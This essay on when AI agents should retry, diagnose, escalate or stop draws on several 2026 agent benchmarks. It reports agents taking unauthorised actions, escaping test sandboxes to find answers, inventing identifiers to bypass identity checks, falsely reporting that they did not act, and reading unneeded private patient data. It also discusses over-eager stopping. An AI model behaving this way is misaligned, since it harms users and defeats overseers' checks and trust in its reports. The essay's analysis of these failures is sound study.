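People have much less spare capacity than servers. Suppose every failed attempt alerts an engineer, who spends two minutes looking into it. The rule given earlier for retrying before reading the log needs one more term, $h$, for the harm that a failed attempt does to others:

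$$(r+h)(1-t) < q\,t\,c.$$

As before, $r$ is the length of a rerun, $t$ is the probability that the cause is transient, $q$ is the probability that a rerun then passes, and $c$ is the time to read the log. For a six-second rerun with $t = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ and $c = 1$ minute, the left side is 0.05 without the engineer and the right side is 0.4, so the agent should retry first. Including the engineer's two minutes raises the left side to 1.05, so the agent should read the log first. An agent whose instructions and training leave out $h$ will retry in both cases, which is correct for the times it takes into account.

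### When repeating an action is safe

Repeating an action is safe only if the action is idempotent, meaning that a second execution changes nothing. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer $100. The command "set the refund on this order to $100" has the same result whether it runs once or five times, but "send this customer $100" pays the customer again each time it runs.

An agent can safely resend a payment if an error proves that the server rejected it, but after a timeout the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. Suppose 30% of the payment requests that time out have actually gone through. If an agent's request times out five times before the sixth attempt returns a confirmation, the customer has received an average of 1.5 extra payments, with an 83% chance of at least one.

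Payment services often guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique number that the sender attaches to a request. If the same number arrives twice, the server returns the first result without paying again. This works well for automatic retries, because the harness can reuse the number. If the model writes a fresh request, the harness may attach a new number, and the server will treat it as a new payment. Duplicate emails are harder to prevent, because an agent may reword a message before resending it, and a mail server has no way to identify the two versions as duplicates.

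An action can be idempotent in one respect and not in another. Moving a meeting to 11:00 twice leaves the calendar as it was after the first move, but the guests may get two notices. Repeating "delete the oldest backup" removes a different backup each time. If an agent sets a refund to $100 and a colleague then corrects it to $80, setting it to $100 again undoes the correction. In all these cases the agent can avoid the harm by running a quick check first, such as looking up the order before it repeats a refund.

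*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a related problem, in which agents make changes the user did not authorise. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket. Eleven models from early 2026 each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in half of those runs the change reached someone outside the organisation. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, even though the two models completed similar shares of the tasks.

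An evaluator that checks only whether the agent reached its goal can miss unauthorised changes, which occurred in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. That figure overstates the problem for clear requests because it includes ambiguous ones, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. For ambiguous requests, the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking as a violation, and it can count the goal as met by default. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change.

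The benchmark would probably miss many duplicated effects. It compares the distinct changes an agent made with the permitted ones but does not count how often each change happened, so an agent that sent the same permitted reply twice could pass.

### From a safe action to a riskier one

Breaking a retry loop does not necessarily make an agent safer, because the agent may then try something more drastic. The troubleshooting rule described earlier ranks possible fixes by their probability of working per minute. Suppose a shop's ordering system is down and the harmless fixes have all failed. Restoring yesterday's backup takes five minutes and has a 60% chance of working, or 0.12 per minute. Handing over to an engineer takes ten minutes and always works, or 0.1 per minute. The rule therefore ranks the backup first, even though restoring it erases a day of customers' orders. If the agent counts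 those lost orders as an extra hour of work, the backup's ratio falls to about 0.009, and the agent should hand over.

As safe fixes fail, the remaining fixes, including dangerous ones, seem more likely to work. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly but ignores the harm a fix could do will try a dangerous fix sooner than one that keeps repeating a safe fix. Better diagnosis therefore helps only if the agent also has a reasonable estimate of the damage each fix could do.

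Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can act on its first mistake and make the situation worse. The article also lists several cases from the summer of 2026 in which models under test got past the limits of their test environments, some of them to look up answers to their task. These cases are evidence that capable models sometimes take a forbidden route to a goal. The article does not report that repeated failures came first, so the cases are not evidence that persistence led the models to do this.

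### What developers want a blocked agent to do

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in THE Journal that month, reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes the behavior the company wants, not how its models behave.

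An agent can follow such a rule only if it knows whether it has run into a restriction or a fault. A request may be refused because somebody decided to keep the agent out, or only because somebody mistyped a setting. Zhao and colleagues recorded one run in which an agent mistook a missing program for a lack of permission. A quick check that distinguishes restrictions from faults helps an agent respect the former without giving up when it meets the latter.

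An agent may not find a permitted action after a forbidden one is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested a safety layer that screened the actions of two small open models in simulated airline and shop customer service. The layer blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but the agents rarely recovered after a block. The recovery rate was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in simpler tasks and close to zero in complex shop tasks. In most settings, agents reached the goal without breaking a rule in fewer than 5% of runs. When they reached it by breaking a rule, it was mainly because they invented customer identifiers and so bypassed a required identity check. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these rates probably don't apply to the agents that companies now deploy.

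*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 larger models stop when they should. The benchmark has 263 tasks, each in two versions that differ in a single detail. The agent can properly finish the task in one version, but in the other the changed detail makes finishing wrong, and the agent should refuse or ask the user. An agent earns credit for a task only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

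The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right on 59.5% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 59.4%. The type of problem made a large difference. This table gives the share of tasks in which the model stopped when it should have, counting only tasks it had shown it could complete.

| Model | Stopped after an essential tool failed | Stopped when records contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|
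| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.0% | 28.3% |

Each column rests on fewer than 40 tasks, each run once, so small differences between models mean little. The contrast between the columns is more convincing. Several models almost always stop when a tool plainly fails, but usually carry on when the only sign of a problem is a conflict between two records.

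More checking would not have prevented most of these errors. In the categories where the problem emerged only during the work, agents that failed to stop had already seen the problem in a tool's output in 74% of cases.

Agents also act before they check. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped, it took the action and then reported that it had not. That is worse than an ordinary mistake, because a user who believes the report has no reason to undo the damage. In one run, Opus 4.7 used another tool to avoid a check that the task required, which Microsoft's draft forbids.

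### When stopping is the mistake

An agent that gives up too easily also harms its users. An agent that stops at the first timeout doesn't help someone who needs a flight tonight. In most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had recovered from an error, so stopping at the first error would have made those runs fail.

The models tested in *AgentAbstain* make different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 79.0% of the tasks where it should have, but finished only 76.5% of the tasks it should have finished. Gemini 3 Flash finished 91.7% but stopped in only 43.6%. Which model is safer depends on the work, since failing to stop does little harm when an agent is drafting a summary but a lot when it is sending money.

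By the threshold Yamin and colleagues used for decisions with stated penalties, an agent needs to be 98% sure that acting is right before it makes a bank transfer, if the penalty is 500 for a mistake and 10 for a delay. It needs to be only 9% sure before it repeats a search where a mistake has a penalty of 1 and the penalty for delay is still 10. Liu and colleagues found little sign that agents account for this difference in stakes. The agents stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of tasks that asked only for a report.

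An agent that stops also has to tell someone. In 17.8% of runs where an agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but never clearly refused or asked for clarification. A user may then assume that the booking was made and find out too late to make one.

It may be possible to reduce both kinds of mistake together. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks and found none that consistently combined a high completion rate on authorised work with reliable blocking of hidden harm. An add-on designed to correct the agent's reasoning raised the completion rate in all ten setups tested. Blocking stayed as good or improved in eight of them and worsened in the other two.

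### Private data in diagnostic reads

An agent that investigates reads more, and some of what it reads may be private. The log of a failed payment can contain a customer's name and address. In the build example, reading the log takes 1 minute and saves 5, for a net saving of 4 minutes. If exposing the log's contents to the agent is worse than losing those 4 minutes, the agent should apply the fix without reading the log.

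Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, studied this risk with medical agents. They planted unique strings in the identity details of 100 invented patients to track when an agent fetched those details and whether they appeared in its answer. On tasks that required only clinical information, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus still fetched identity details in 11% to 38% of trials. This had no clear benefit, as answers were about equally complete without the extra details. Under the strictest privacy instructions, between 48% and 93% of these unneeded reads left no trace in the answer, so a hospital that reviewed only answers would have missed them.

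Those totals overstate the problem in ordinary use, because most of the unneeded reads followed prompts that included pressure to make them, such as a claim that somebody had already approved access. With some privacy instructions, the three models fetched identity details in 43% to 76% of trials after such a claim, but in only 0.3% to 1.3% after a plain request.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded reads, but under one set of instructions it missed 15.4% of the reads its tasks required. GPT-5.5 made unneeded reads in 20.9% of trials under the loosest instructions and in none under the two strictest. The paper's abstract understates this by reporting no unneeded reads for GPT-5.5.

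Lee and colleagues had better results when a separate model reviewed each read before it happened. With Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, the harness blocked every unneeded read that DeepSeek proposed under the strictest instructions, and wrongly blocked only 0.6% of the necessary ones. The reviewer worked from the same criterion the researchers had used to decide which reads were necessary. A hospital would have to write its own criterion, so it should expect more errors.

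More capable agents may be worse in this respect. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), all ten agents took in data from outside the scope of their task. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so in 6.77% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 51.95%. The rank correlation between completing tasks and taking in such data was 0.82 across the agents, though this could be partly because weak agents gave up before they reached any private data. Neither study looked at what agents read after a failure, which is when an agent has the best reason to open a file it would otherwise leave alone.

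### Diagnosis and obstacles that an agent should respect

An agent will not get past a restriction by only repeating a refused request, but it might if it works out why the system refused. It could then ask the right person for access or find another way in. This is the most serious objection to treating better diagnosis as a safety improvement, because both use the same diagnostic skill.

*AgentAbstain* gives some evidence that restraint does not automatically improve with ability. On any given task, a model that could finish the ordinary version was slightly less likely to stop when it should have, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models finished more tasks but became worse at stopping.

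An agent can also gather the relevant facts and still not see that it should leave something alone. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless-sounding requests in environments that contained reasons for caution. Some limits were not stated outright. For example, an agent might have to work out from several files that what looked like old clutter was somebody's protected work. In those cases, most of each model's failures occurred because the agent did not recognise the limit, even though it had found everything it needed to infer it. Fable 5.1 seemed to trust the user's request even when the surrounding evidence weighed against it.

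Developers can leave an agent less to infer by making deliberate restrictions look different from faults. A harness could return "a person has blocked this action; ask before trying another route" instead of just "access denied". The error message is probably a good place for the warning, since reminders in Zhang's time-travel tasks worked best when attached to each record. Those reminders were about reading records, not refusals, so developers would still have to test whether a blocked agent heeds the warning.
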